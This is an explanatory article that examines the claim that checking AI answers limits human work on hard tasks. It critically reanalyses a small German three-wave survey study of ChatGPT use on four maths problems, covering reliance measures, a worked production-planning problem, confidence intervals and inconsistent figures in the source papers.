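# The verification bottleneck: reliance on AI for hard tasks, and accuracy on them

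## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The verification bottleneck is the claim that the work people do with AI is limited by their ability to check its answers. According to the claim, people turn to AI most for the tasks they find hard, get those tasks wrong more often, and cannot check the answers well enough to notice. AI has made answers easy to produce, so the slow and unreliable part of the job is now verification, which means finding out whether an answer is correct. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) named the claim in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, a small survey study at a German campus, but the worry behind it is decades older.

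A borrower who expects to sell their house after seven years is choosing between two mortgages, one with a lower interest rate and the other with lower fees. They can't do the calculation alone, so they ask a chatbot, which returns a page of working and a total cost for each loan. The chatbot may have left out the fees or calculated the cost over thirty years instead of seven. The borrower couldn't spot either mistake by looking at the totals, though they would notice a silly answer for a 15% tip on a restaurant bill. To check the totals, they have to learn the formula, find a calculator they trust, or ask somebody who knows.

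### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the claim is an argument:

1. People rely on AI more as tasks get harder.
2. On harder tasks, people are worse at telling right AI answers from wrong ones.
3. So more errors get through, and accuracy suffers.
4. So checking answers, and not producing them, is what limits the work.

The premises often appear together. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) starts from both, that reliance on AI is heavier and checking is weaker on difficult work, and cites earlier experiments for each. But even if both premises are true, the conclusions don't follow without more information.

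The inference that unnoticed AI errors lower accuracy leaves out how well the person would have done alone. Suppose someone can solve 25 out of 100 hard problems unaided and the AI solves 60. If they accept every AI answer without checking, they miss all 40 errors but still get more than twice as many problems right as they would have alone.

The step to a bottleneck needs something else. Calling checking the bottleneck ought to mean that better checking would improve results more than better production would. Huang and colleagues have a simple model that makes this easy to examine. If a person hands a whole task to an AI, checks the output, and redoes the task whenever they catch an error, the chance of a correct final answer is

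p = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

where p_a is the chance that the AI is right, p_w is the chance that the person gets it right alone, and φ is the chance that the person catches an AI error. In their illustrative case the AI is right 65% of the time and the person 75%. With no checking, delegation gives 65%, which is worse than not using AI. Catching half the errors gives 78%, and catching all of them gives 91%. Checking matters a great deal here.

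For the hard problems above, where the AI is right 60% of the time and the person 25%, the formula shows that perfect checking raises accuracy only from 60% to 70%. Someone who catches an error still has to come up with the right answer, and on hard tasks they mostly can't. An AI that was right 75% of the time would do better with no checking at all. So for a person working alone on very hard tasks, producing answers may still limit accuracy more than checking them does. Catching errors is more valuable if the person can send the task back to the AI and it doesn't repeat its mistake. Knowing that an answer is wrong is also often useful even without a replacement. The borrower, for example, can put off signing. The formula also leaves out the fact that many people reject right answers.

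Engineers ran into a version of this problem in control rooms decades ago. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that companies install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working, which Bainbridge called impossible. Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade from lack of use. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) described the same problem with computer programs that offer solutions. The person remains responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject what the machine offers, so the machine has the practical authority. Woods warned that people in this position may reject everything or stop really deciding.

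### Three meanings of "accuracy falls"

People who say that accuracy falls on hard tasks could be making any of three comparisons, and each needs a different kind of study.

The claim might mean that people using AI do worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. Testing this requires only one group of people and a set of tasks graded by difficulty, but the result would reveal almost nothing about the effect of AI, since people also do worse on hard tasks without it. For example, a group with AI might score 90% on easy problems and 50% on hard ones, while a similar group without AI scores 85% and 25%, which is a larger drop.

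Or they might mean that people do worse on hard tasks with AI than they would have done without it. The argument depends on this comparison. To test it, a researcher has to randomly assign people to work with or without AI on the same tasks, then compare the groups at each level of difficulty. If people choose for themselves, those who are stuck are more likely to ask for help, so AI users could look worse than non-users even if the AI had helped every one of them. Randomising access to a chatbot measures the effect of having one available, which is smaller than the effect of relying on it if many people ignore it.

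The remaining possibility is that people get worse over months of use. To test this, researchers have to follow the same people, give them equally difficult tasks each time, and compare them with others who didn't use AI over the same period. AI systems also change from month to month, so participants should do at least some of the tests without AI. Otherwise researchers could miss a decline in people's skill because the AI improved, or mistake a decline in the AI's performance for a decline in skill.

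### Reliance, and telling right from wrong

Reliance means letting an AI system's output determine one's own answer. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer but uses their own has consulted it without relying on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A customer can distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available.

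Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Discrimination is how well a person separates right AI answers from wrong ones, whatever share they accept overall. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discrimination from caution, which is easily confused with it, using an example scaled up here to 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 70 of them, and each of three people accepts 70 of its answers.

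| | No discrimination | Some discrimination | Perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person accepts | 49 | 60 | 70 |
| AI right, person rejects (underreliance) | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| AI wrong, person accepts (overreliance) | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| AI wrong, person rejects | 9 | 20 | 30 |
| Correct final answers | 58 | 80 | 100 |

All three people rely on the AI equally often, but their scores run from 58 to 100. Someone who rejected only right answers would score 40. A study that reports only how often people followed the AI therefore can't show whether they followed it well. Discrimination shows in the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The person in the left-hand column accepts 70% of both, while the person in the middle accepts 86% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones. Woods made the same distinction in 1985, borrowing from signal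 detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. Woods separated how well someone can tell good solutions from bad and how much evidence they want before accepting one.

Overreliance is an awkward measure of harm because it can rise while accuracy improves. If the person with no discrimination accepted everything, their overreliance would rise from 21 cases to 30, the maximum, but their score would also rise from 58 to 70. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can never be expected to beat the AI alone, and that each rejection lowers their accuracy on average as long as the AI does better than chance. The bottom row of the table also depends on there being only two options, since rejecting a wrong total in an open question like the mortgage doesn't produce the right one.

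Researchers commonly measure reliance on AI with two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. For both ratios, a person answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those in which the person kept the correct answer.

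Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested them on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with help from a classifier that was right on half of the reviews they saw. Among people who got the classifier's verdict without an explanation, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. These people gave up a wrong answer for good advice about 30% of the time and a right answer for bad advice about 28% of the time, and their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after. They seem to have mostly kept their first answers and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR to mean that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well, which seems too generous.

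The ratios are also poorly suited to tasks that people can't do alone. RSR only counts cases where the person was right to begin with, and there are very few of those on such tasks. The mortgage borrower, for example, has no first answer. Both ratios also exclude cases where the person's first answer and the AI's answer are both wrong, although accepting the AI's answer there is still overreliance in the sense used above. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. It also notes that researchers often leave out task difficulty, which is central to this claim, when they measure reliance.

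An alternative is to skip the first answer and compare people who see AI suggestions with a separate group who don't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts questions by whether the majority of each group answered correctly. Participants don't have to commit to an initial answer that they might then cling to, but the method can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

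### Hard for whom?

The word "hard" covers three kinds of difficulty in the four-step argument, which doesn't distinguish between them. People decide whether to ask an AI for help by how hard a task feels to them. Researchers usually grade tasks by how many unaided people get them wrong. The quality of the AI's answer depends on how hard the task is for the AI.

The tasks that people find hard and the tasks that models find hard overlap, but not reliably. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of language models on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items that more people had solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Models also miss items that most people solve. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data" and "papa" that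 over 80% of human puzzle solvers found but that the models of the time missed in more than 92% of cases.

An AI model's own rating isn't a reliable measure of how hard a task is. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. The ratings identified the very hardest problems, but among the rest they barely predicted which ones the models later got right. Models aren't good judges of difficulty for humans either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), their estimates agreed more with each other than with data from real students, and tended to underestimate the questions' difficulty.

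The argument is strongest for tasks that are hard for both the person and the AI. Heavy reliance is sensible when a task is hard for people but easy for the AI. If the task is easy for people but hard for the AI, a quick check will often catch the mistake, provided someone does it. A study that grades tasks only by human error rates doesn't separate tasks that are hard for both from those that are hard only for people, so it could find rising reliance on "hard" tasks without finding a problem.

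### Nobody can check, or nobody has time

Checking might hold work up because people lack either the competence or the capacity to do it. The mortgage borrower lacks the competence to check the total, however long they spend on it. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, describes an executive assistant who uses AI to draft itineraries and briefings. The assistant has caught enough problems to be wary and now sets aside time to check everything. She knows how to check but may run out of time, which is a limit of capacity.

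Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, make a similar distinction for scientific research, between the time evaluation takes and the expertise and attention it requires. The distinction isn't sharp, since an expert may check in minutes a claim that would take a novice days, and the novice may be unable to check other claims at all.

Capacity is the easier of the two to write down. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of outputs that get checked when there is more to check than people can manage:

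checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

G is the number of outputs, κ is the human effort needed to check each one, V is the total effort available, and m is the share of checking that machines can do. If machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have half the time they need for the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Doubling the number of outputs lowers it to 40%. Harder material also lowers it, because it raises κ. The checked share does not measure how many of the unchecked outputs are wrong.

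Something like this happened at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which had ordered its programmers to double their output. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how approval can become a formality, with reviewers relying on proxy signals because they no longer have time to understand what they approve. Still, a silent approval isn't an error. Some of those changes may have needed no comment, and a count of approvals doesn't separate them from the ones that nobody read.

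Adding reviewers or slowing the flow of work would ease a shortage of capacity, but it wouldn't help the borrower, who needs knowledge or a different way of checking. The four-step argument is mainly about competence, because it depends on people failing to recognise wrong answers when they see them. Evidence that reviewers are overloaded therefore supports the argument's conclusion that checking limits the work, but not its premise that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

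## The three-wave study behind the claim

Hümmer and colleagues base the claim on a questionnaire they ran three times in 2025 among students and staff at the European Campus Rottal-Inn, part of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany. In each round, or wave, people answered the same four maths problems. They could use ChatGPT, and those who did said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

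The same team had already described the third wave separately in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), where the lead author's name is spelled differently. That paper gives a fuller account of the hardest problem and of the mistake many people made on it.

### The participants and the questionnaire

Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether (2025) describe the method in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture*. The first wave ran from 29 January to 19 February, the second from 4 to 16 April and the third from 25 June to 9 July. The study lasted a little over five months, which the main paper rounds up to six.

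The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists, classes, lab sessions and social media. The first wave had 21 participants, the second had 36 and the third had 23. Some people dropped out between waves and others joined. The results compare percentages across waves instead of following individuals.

About half of the participants were under 30. Students made up 9 of the 21 participants in the first wave and about 60% of the later two. Most participants already knew AI tools well. The share using AI daily rose from 52% in the first wave to 64% in the second and 96% in the third, by which time everyone in the sample used ChatGPT. Participants considered AI only moderately reliable, rating it an average of 4.1 in the first wave and 4.9 in the third on a scale from 1 to 8.

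The questionnaire was online and in English, took 10 to 15 minutes, and stayed the same in every wave. Some questions were optional, so the number of answers varies by question. The study had no comparison group working without AI. The researchers also ran no inferential tests, which estimate how easily chance alone could produce a difference. They describe the study as a pilot and report counts, percentages and averages.

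In the questionnaire, participants picked the sequence of steps that best described how they tackle a difficult or complex problem. In the first wave, the most common choice was to think, use paper, sketches and books, and then work on the problem further (38%). By the third wave, it was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then work on the problem further, which had risen from 14% to 39%. Nobody in any wave chose the sequence that consisted only of asking ChatGPT, rephrasing the question and asking again.

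The share of people who said they used AI for "checking of correctness" rose from 52% to 70%. When describing how they approach difficult problems, one third-wave participant wrote only "Ask ChatGPT." Another described asking ChatGPT, checking the answer on Google and perhaps rephrasing the question.

### The four problems

The researchers chose four problems that they expected to get steadily harder:

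1. *A percentage.* What is 20% of 150?
2. *A right triangle.* People had to use Pythagoras's theorem to identify a right angle. A question of this kind might give sides of 5, 12 and 13, which do form a right triangle because 25 + 144 = 169.
3. *Two draws.* People had to work out a probability over two draws, where the first draw changes the odds for the second. If a bag holds three red balls and two blue ones, for instance, the chance of drawing two reds is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%. Someone who forgets that the first ball is no longer in the bag gets 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%.
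4. *A production plan.* A factory makes two products, and people had to find the mix that earns the most.

The researchers labelled the first problem simple, the second difficult and the other two complex. Participants also rated the problems themselves, as "simple", "difficult", "complex" or "not solvable". They then said whether they would ask ChatGPT and submitted an answer, which the researchers marked right or wrong.

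Nobody in any wave rated a problem unsolvable, and nearly everyone called the percentage problem simple. Opinions differed more on the other problems. In the third wave, 39% called the triangle question simple and 57% called it difficult. The share who called the production plan complex rose from 32% in the first wave to 61% in the third, although the problem hadn't changed.

### Working through the production problem

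Hümmer and colleagues refer readers to the methodology paper for the wording of the problems, but the methodology paper doesn't give it. The companion paper has enough detail to reconstruct the production problem. The factory can make at most 100 units in total, and at most 20 more units of product B than of product A. A plan of 100 A and no B earns 5,000, so each A must earn 50. A plan of 80 A and 20 B earns 4,600. The 80 A earn 4,000 of that, which leaves 600 for the 20 B, or 30 each.

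Writing A and B for the number of units of each product, the task is to make

profit = 50A + 30B

as large as possible while keeping to these limits:

- A + B ≤ 100
- B ≤ A + 20
- A and B can't be negative

This is a small case of linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity when both the quantity and the limits on it follow straight lines. On a graph with A on one axis and B on the other, the plans within the limits fill a four-sided shape. Profit changes at a constant rate along any straight line across the shape, so it can't rise and then fall along that line. At least one of the best plans is therefore at a corner, and comparing the four corners is enough to find it. The last row of the table adds the plan that many participants chose, which isn't at a corner.

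| Plan | Units of A | Units of B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner: make nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner: only B, as much as the 20-unit rule permits | 0 | 20 | 600 |
| Corner: both limits reached | 40 | 60 | 3,800 |
| Corner: only A | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Popular wrong answer | 80 | 20 | 4,600 |

There is also a way to see the answer without a graph. One unit of A uses up exactly as much of the 100-unit capacity as one unit of B but earns 20 more. Replacing a B with an A therefore always adds 20 to the profit, and it never breaks the other rule, which only stops the factory from making too much B. So the factory should keep swapping until no B is left. In symbols:

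50A + 30B = 50(A + B) − 20B ≤ 5,000 − 20B

No plan can earn more than 5,000, and any plan that includes B earns less. The rule about 20 units doesn't change the best plan, although it takes up much of the reader's attention.

In the third wave, 11 of 23 people found the best plan. Many of the others answered 80 units of A and 20 of B. Huemmer and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated the 20-unit limit as a target to hit exactly, or felt that a sensible plan should include some of both products.

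The first explanation needs a small change to fit the numbers. If B had to exceed A by exactly 20 and the factory used its full capacity, the plan would be 40 A and 60 B, which earns only 3,800. Someone would get 80 and 20 by reading the rule as requiring 20 units of B and then filling the remaining capacity with A. The questionnaire didn't record how people reasoned, so both explanations are guesses based on the answers. The researchers recommend recording the intermediate steps in future.

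### An allowed plan and the best plan

The production problem shows how an answer can pass a person's checks and still contain an error. Suppose ChatGPT proposes 80 A and 20 B. A careful person adds up the units and gets 100, which is within the capacity. They see that B doesn't exceed A, so the plan also meets the 20-unit rule. They add the profits, 4,000 and 600, and get 4,600, which matches ChatGPT's figure. All three checks pass in less than a minute.

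But these checks only confirm that the factory could carry out the plan and that the profit is calculated correctly. The question was which plan earns the most, and 3,511 whole-number plans satisfy the limits. You can't tell from 80 and 20 alone that one of the others is better.

A single better plan proves the answer wrong, and the neighboring plan of 81 A and 19 B is better, earning 4,620. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but the person has to think of trying another plan, which they may not do if the first one seems to have passed.

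Confirming that 100 A and no B is the best plan requires a reason that rules out all the others. Comparing the corners provides one, and so does the argument about swapping B for A. Someone who knows either argument can confirm the plan quickly, but someone who knows neither could check dozens of plans, find nothing better than 5,000, and still not have a proof.

This also makes it less clear what participants meant when they said they could prove an answer. A participant with the answer 80 and 20 might have been thinking of checking the limits and the profit, which they could do.

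### How many answers were right

The table gives the number of correct answers out of all the answers that people submitted.

| Problem | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 20/20 (100.0%) | 28/31 (90.3%) | 20/21 (95.2%) |
| Right triangle | 17/20 (85.0%) | 21/22 (95.5%) | 17/21 (81.0%) |
| Two draws | 13/20 (65.0%) | 11/20 (55.0%) | 12/18 (66.7%) |
| Production plan | 10/20 (50.0%) | 7/15 (46.7%) | 11/23 (47.8%) |
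| All four | 60/80 (75.0%) | 67/88 (76.1%) | 60/83 (72.3%) |

Accuracy fell steeply from easier to harder problems (the difficulty gradient). In the first and third waves, each problem had a lower share of correct answers than the one before it. The second wave was a slight exception, since people did better on the triangle problem than on the percentage problem. About half of the answers to the production problem were correct in every wave.

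Not everyone answered every problem. Only 15 of the 36 people in the second wave submitted a production plan, and five of the 23 in the third wave skipped the question about two draws. Huemmer and colleagues suspect people were more likely to skip problems they found hard or slow.

Hümmer and colleagues point to the bottom row. Daily use of AI nearly doubled over the study, but overall accuracy stayed at about three quarters and ended slightly lower than it began. They take this as a sign that using more AI hadn't made people better at the problems.

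Both papers also have a table that lists third-wave accuracy as 13.0% on the production plan and 90.5% on the percentage task. The counts of right and wrong answers instead give 47.8% and 95.2%, and the main paper uses 47.8% in its discussion.

### Using AI, and being able to check it

The researchers asked about AI use in two ways. The first was a general question about whether people used AI for simple, difficult and complex problems. Participants could say yes to more than one category, and they decided for themselves which of their problems belonged in each. One participant, asked about complex problems, replied that they didn't have any. The researchers also asked whether participants could check that a solution to each kind of problem was correct, including a solution from AI.

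| Kind of problem | Use AI: wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Can check: wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 61.9% | 58.0% | 56.5% | 100.0% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex | 47.6% | 44.4% | 47.8% | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

The row for difficult problems is central to the researchers' argument. Between the second and third waves, the share of people who used AI for difficult problems rose from 53% to 74%, while the share who thought they could check the solutions fell from 91% to 68%. Hümmer and colleagues call this a "verification paradox" because people turned to AI most for a kind of problem where many doubted they could check its solutions.

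The other rows fit this description less well. In the first two waves, people reported using AI most for simple problems. In all three waves, they reported using it least for complex problems, which they felt least able to check. Hümmer and colleagues interpret this as good judgment by people who had learned that AI is most useful for demanding but well-defined problems, and who were more careful with open-ended or high-stakes ones.

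Participants also became less sure they could solve problems without help. The share who thought they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% in the first wave to 73% in the third. For complex problems it fell from 70% to 64%, and for simple ones it was 100% at the start and the end.

The second way of asking about AI use was tied to the four problems. These are the percentages who said they had asked ChatGPT:

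| Problem | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| Right triangle | 26.3% | 25.0% | 43.5% |
| Two draws | 72.2% | 48.1% | 59.1% |
| Production plan | 41.2% | 44.0% | 63.6% |

In this study, people asked ChatGPT for help more often with the harder problems. Hardly anybody used it to calculate 20% of 150, while about six in ten asked it about each of the last two problems in the third wave. Over the study, use for the production plan rose by 22 percentage points, and use for the two draws fell and then partly recovered.

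People's stated intentions to use ChatGPT didn't quite follow their own ratings of difficulty. In the third wave, more people rated the production plan complex than the two draws (61% against 43%), but fewer said they would ask ChatGPT about it (52% against 70%). Huemmer and colleagues think that familiarity with the subject, habit and how easy an answer looks to check also influence the decision. The figures on ChatGPT use measure consulting it, not relying on its answers.

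### The two gaps

Hümmer and colleagues combine the answers about confidence with the marks for accuracy to get two measures.

The *belief-performance gap* is the percentage of people who think a solution is correct minus the percentage of answers that are correct. A positive number suggests overconfidence. For the production plan in the third wave, 93.8% of people thought the solution was correct and 47.8% of the answers were, so the gap is +46.0 percentage points.

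The *proof-belief gap* is the percentage of people who say they could prove the solution correct minus the percentage who think it is correct. For the same problem, 80.0% said they could prove the solution correct and 93.8% thought it was correct, so the gap is −13.8 points. A negative gap means more people believed the solution than felt able to prove it.

In the companion paper, Huemmer and colleagues note that the figures for belief and proof come from people who consulted ChatGPT on the problem, while the percentage of correct answers is based on everyone who attempted it. The table shows both gaps in percentage points. The third-wave figures are calculated from the counts of correct answers. The first wave has no entry for the percentage problem because nobody asked ChatGPT about it.

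| Problem | Belief-performance: wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Proof-belief: wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | – | +9.7 | +4.8 | – | −3.6 | −9.1 |
| Right triangle | +3.9 | −3.2 | +12.8 | +5.5 | −10.5 | −12.8 |
| Two draws | +27.9 | +23.9 | +21.5 | −22.3 | −16.4 | −16.8 |
| Production plan | +13.6 | +34.6 | +46.0 | +3.1 | −17.7 | −13.8 |

The belief-performance gap is much larger for the last two problems than for the first two. It also grew a lot for the production plan, almost entirely because people became more confident. The share who thought the solution was correct rose from 64% to 81%, then 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed close to half. For the two draws, the gap shrank a little with each wave.

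The proof-belief gap is negative in nine of the eleven cases and widest for the two draws. Hümmer and colleagues read this as a sign that people knew they couldn't verify some of the solutions they believed. They also worry about the people who said they could verify theirs. On the production plan in the third wave, 80.0% claimed to have a proof, but 47.8% of answers were correct, a difference of 32.2 points.

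Knowing that AI often makes mistakes on complex problems didn't seem to make participants doubt a particular answer. In the third wave, 22 people answered a general question about the results they got from AI on complex problems. Only one said that all of them were correct, and just over half said that only some were. Yet when the same wave considered a particular solution to the production problem, nearly everyone thought it was right.

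### The conclusion that Hümmer and colleagues draw

On the harder problems, people stayed confident in the solutions but were less accurate and less confident in checking them. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved "from solution generation to solution verification". The companion paper had reached the same conclusion from the third wave alone.

They offer two explanations for why checking is so hard. The first comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that people can keep only a limited amount in mind at once. Following someone else's long solution may take more working memory than a person has available, especially if they don't know the subject well. The second is that AI explanations are fluent, which can make readers feel they understand a solution they couldn't reconstruct or defend.

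They state their conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. In one passage they write that the data provide "definitive evidence" that the main challenge has shifted to validation. But in the abstract they call the results exploratory, and in the discussion they accept that the study can't show that AI caused the gaps. People who were worse at checking may have turned to AI more, or the waves may differ because different people took part. They say that settling the matter would take randomised trials and direct tests of whether people can find errors planted in AI solutions.

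The paper ends with recommendations called ACTIVE, which stands for awareness, critical verification, transparent integration, iterative skill development, verification confidence calibration and ethical evaluation. In practice, this means people should check AI answers against independent sources, record where they changed or overruled them, regularly solve problems without AI, and compare how confident they felt with how often they were right. Hümmer and colleagues haven't tested whether following the framework improves results.

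## What the study's figures support

In the third wave, 95.2% of people correctly worked out 20% of 150, and 47.8% found the best production plan. Hümmer and colleagues describe this difference as a decline in accuracy, but almost any group would do worse on the second problem, with or without AI.

Accuracy fell about as much from the easiest problem to the hardest before AI use rose as it did afterward. The share of correct answers dropped by 50 percentage points in the first wave, when 52% of participants used AI every day, and by 47 in the third, when 96% did. If using AI more made people worse at hard problems in particular, the drop would probably have grown.

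Difficulty may not be the only cause of the slope. Each level of difficulty has one problem, or two at the top, so the levels also differ in topic, wording and the kind of answer people had to give. Huemmer and colleagues concede that they never formally calibrated the problems and that the results may reflect features of particular problems. For example, the rule about 20 extra units in the production problem may have led many people to the same wrong answer. A similar trap in the triangle question might have made that question the hardest.

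### No comparison with people working alone

The study had no group working without AI, and the published tables don't split the answers by whether people had asked ChatGPT.

In the third wave, 14 people said they had asked ChatGPT about the production plan, and 11 of the 23 submitted plans were right. These published totals are consistent with a success rate among ChatGPT users anywhere from 14% (2 of 14), if all nine other people were right, to 79% (11 of 14), if none of them were.

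Comparing the waves also doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped. For the production plan, ChatGPT use rose by 22 points and accuracy barely changed. For the problem about two draws, use fell from 72% to 48% and then rose to 59%, while accuracy fell from 65% to 55% and then rose to 67%. With about 20 answers per wave, neither pattern is strong evidence, though the second alone might suggest that ChatGPT helped.

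### Change over five months

Hümmer and colleagues write that accuracy on the production problem deteriorated from 50.0% to 47.8%. Those percentages represent 10 correct answers out of 20 and 11 out of 23. With one more correct answer in the third wave, accuracy would have risen from 50.0% to 52.2%.

A confidence interval gives a sense of how far chance could have moved a percentage from such a small group. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

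(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the production plan it gives:

| Wave | Correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 20 | 50.0% | 30% to 70% |
| 2 | 7 of 15 | 46.7% | 25% to 70% |
| 3 | 11 of 23 | 47.8% | 29% to 67% |

The intervals overlap almost completely. Combining the first and third by Newcombe's method, a common way to compare two percentages, gives a range for the change in accuracy from a fall of 30 percentage points to a rise of 26. The data therefore don't show whether accuracy fell, stayed flat or rose, and the study could have missed a large improvement. These calculations also treat the participants as random samples of separate people, but they were volunteers and some may have taken part more than once.

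The overall figures of 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3% have the same weakness. The first and third waves each had 60 right answers, and the third had three more wrong ones. The figures also depend on which problems people skipped. In the second wave, only 15 of the 88 answers were production plans, which raised the overall figure. Weighting each problem equally changes the figures to 75.0%, 71.9% and 72.7%, and the second wave goes from the best to the worst.

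The mix of participants also changed between waves. The share with a postgraduate degree went from 62% to 47% and then 52%, which could easily affect scores on maths problems. In their methodology paper, Hümmer and colleagues planned to address this by comparing the same people across waves and by using multilevel models, which separate differences between people from changes within each person. The published results contain neither analysis. Their total of 80 participants is the sum of the three waves (21, 36 and 23), so anyone who took part in more than one wave is counted more than once.

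Participants who returned saw the same four problems again. They may have remembered the answers or looked them up between waves, which would raise later scores and could hide a decline in skill. Because everyone could use ChatGPT in every wave, the scores don't measure what people could do alone.

### Where people used AI and where they went wrong

The study's figures don't support the abstract's claim that people relied on AI most for difficult tasks, "precisely where performance metrics showed greatest vulnerability". In the third wave, 73.9% of people reported using AI for difficult problems, but they were answering a general question about problems in their own lives. The problem that the researchers labelled difficult was the triangle question, and 81% of answers to it were correct. The greatest vulnerability was on the production plan, which they labelled complex. Only 47.8% of people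 said they used AI for complex problems and, by coincidence, 47.8% of the production plans were correct. In the first wave, people reported using AI most for simple problems.

The study's best evidence that people turn to AI more as tasks get harder comes from the third-wave answers about the four specific problems. The more errors people made on a problem, the more of them had asked ChatGPT about it.

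The evidence that people relied on ChatGPT more for harder tasks is thin. The last increase, from 59.1% on the two draws to 63.6% on the production plan, is a difference of one person (13 versus 14). In both earlier waves, more people asked ChatGPT about the two draws than about the production plan, although the production plan had the lowest accuracy each time. The questionnaire also didn't record whether people used the answer they got.

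### Less confident, or less able?

When participants rated their own abilities in general, their confidence in checking changed the most. Between the second and third waves, the share who thought they could check solutions to difficult problems fell from 32 of 35 people to 15 of 22. The 95% interval for that fall is about 3 to 45 percentage points, so unlike the change in accuracy, it isn't easy to dismiss as noise. But singling out this comparison from many after seeing the data makes a chance result more likely. Between the first wave, when 18 of 21 people thought they could check, and the third, the interval runs from a fall of 40 points to a rise of 8.

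Between the first and third waves, the share of participants who said they could prove the solution correct rose from 66.7% to 80.0% on the production problem. It fell from 94.4% to 81.0% on the triangle problem and hardly changed on the two draws. If participants were losing confidence in their ability to check hard solutions, that share should have fallen on the hardest problem.

Hümmer and colleagues suggest that AI may have strengthened people's ability to validate the production plan, but they treat the fall in confidence on difficult problems as a sign that skills were eroding. Both explanations assume that confidence tracks ability, which is doubtful because the study's main finding is that people were overconfident. If people were too sure of themselves at first, a fall in confidence might mean they had become more realistic. The researchers acknowledge that they never independently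 measured how well anyone could check a solution.

Huemmer and colleagues also conclude that participants lacked the habit of refining AI answers through repeated checks, because nobody chose the sequence "ChatGPT, Reformulation, ChatGPT, Reformulation". But that option included no thinking or outside sources. Several of the methods participants described in their own words did involve repeated checking. One person's routine for complex problems was to think, research, ask ChatGPT, check, reformulate if necessary, ask again and check again.

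### Figures that conflict

Some of the study's figures appear in two versions:

| Figure | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct production plans, wave 3 | 47.8% | 13.0% |
| Belief-performance gap, production plan, wave 3 | +46.0 points | +80.8 points |
| Belief-performance gap, triangle, wave 3 | +12.8 points | −21.8 points |
| Participants using AI daily, wave 1 | 52.4% | 76.2% |

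The first conflict matters most because it causes the second. A share of 13.0% would mean 3 correct plans out of 23 instead of 11. The count of 11 is almost certainly right, since it is the only one consistent with the reported total of 60 correct answers across the four problems. But Huemmer and colleagues put the 80.8-point gap in their abstract and conclusion, so someone who reads only those sections will see a gap nearly twice as large as the counts support.

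The abstract by Hümmer and colleagues has a different problem in that it mixes figures from two waves. The belief-performance gap of 34.6 points on the most complex problem is from the second wave, and the proof-belief gap of −13.8 points is from the third. In the body of the paper, they write that the use of AI on the production problem rose from 44.4% to 63.6%. But 44.4% is the share who said in wave 1 that they would use ChatGPT, and 63.6% is the share who said in wave 3 that they had. The share who had actually asked it rose from 41.2% to 63.6%, so this mix-up makes the rise look smaller.

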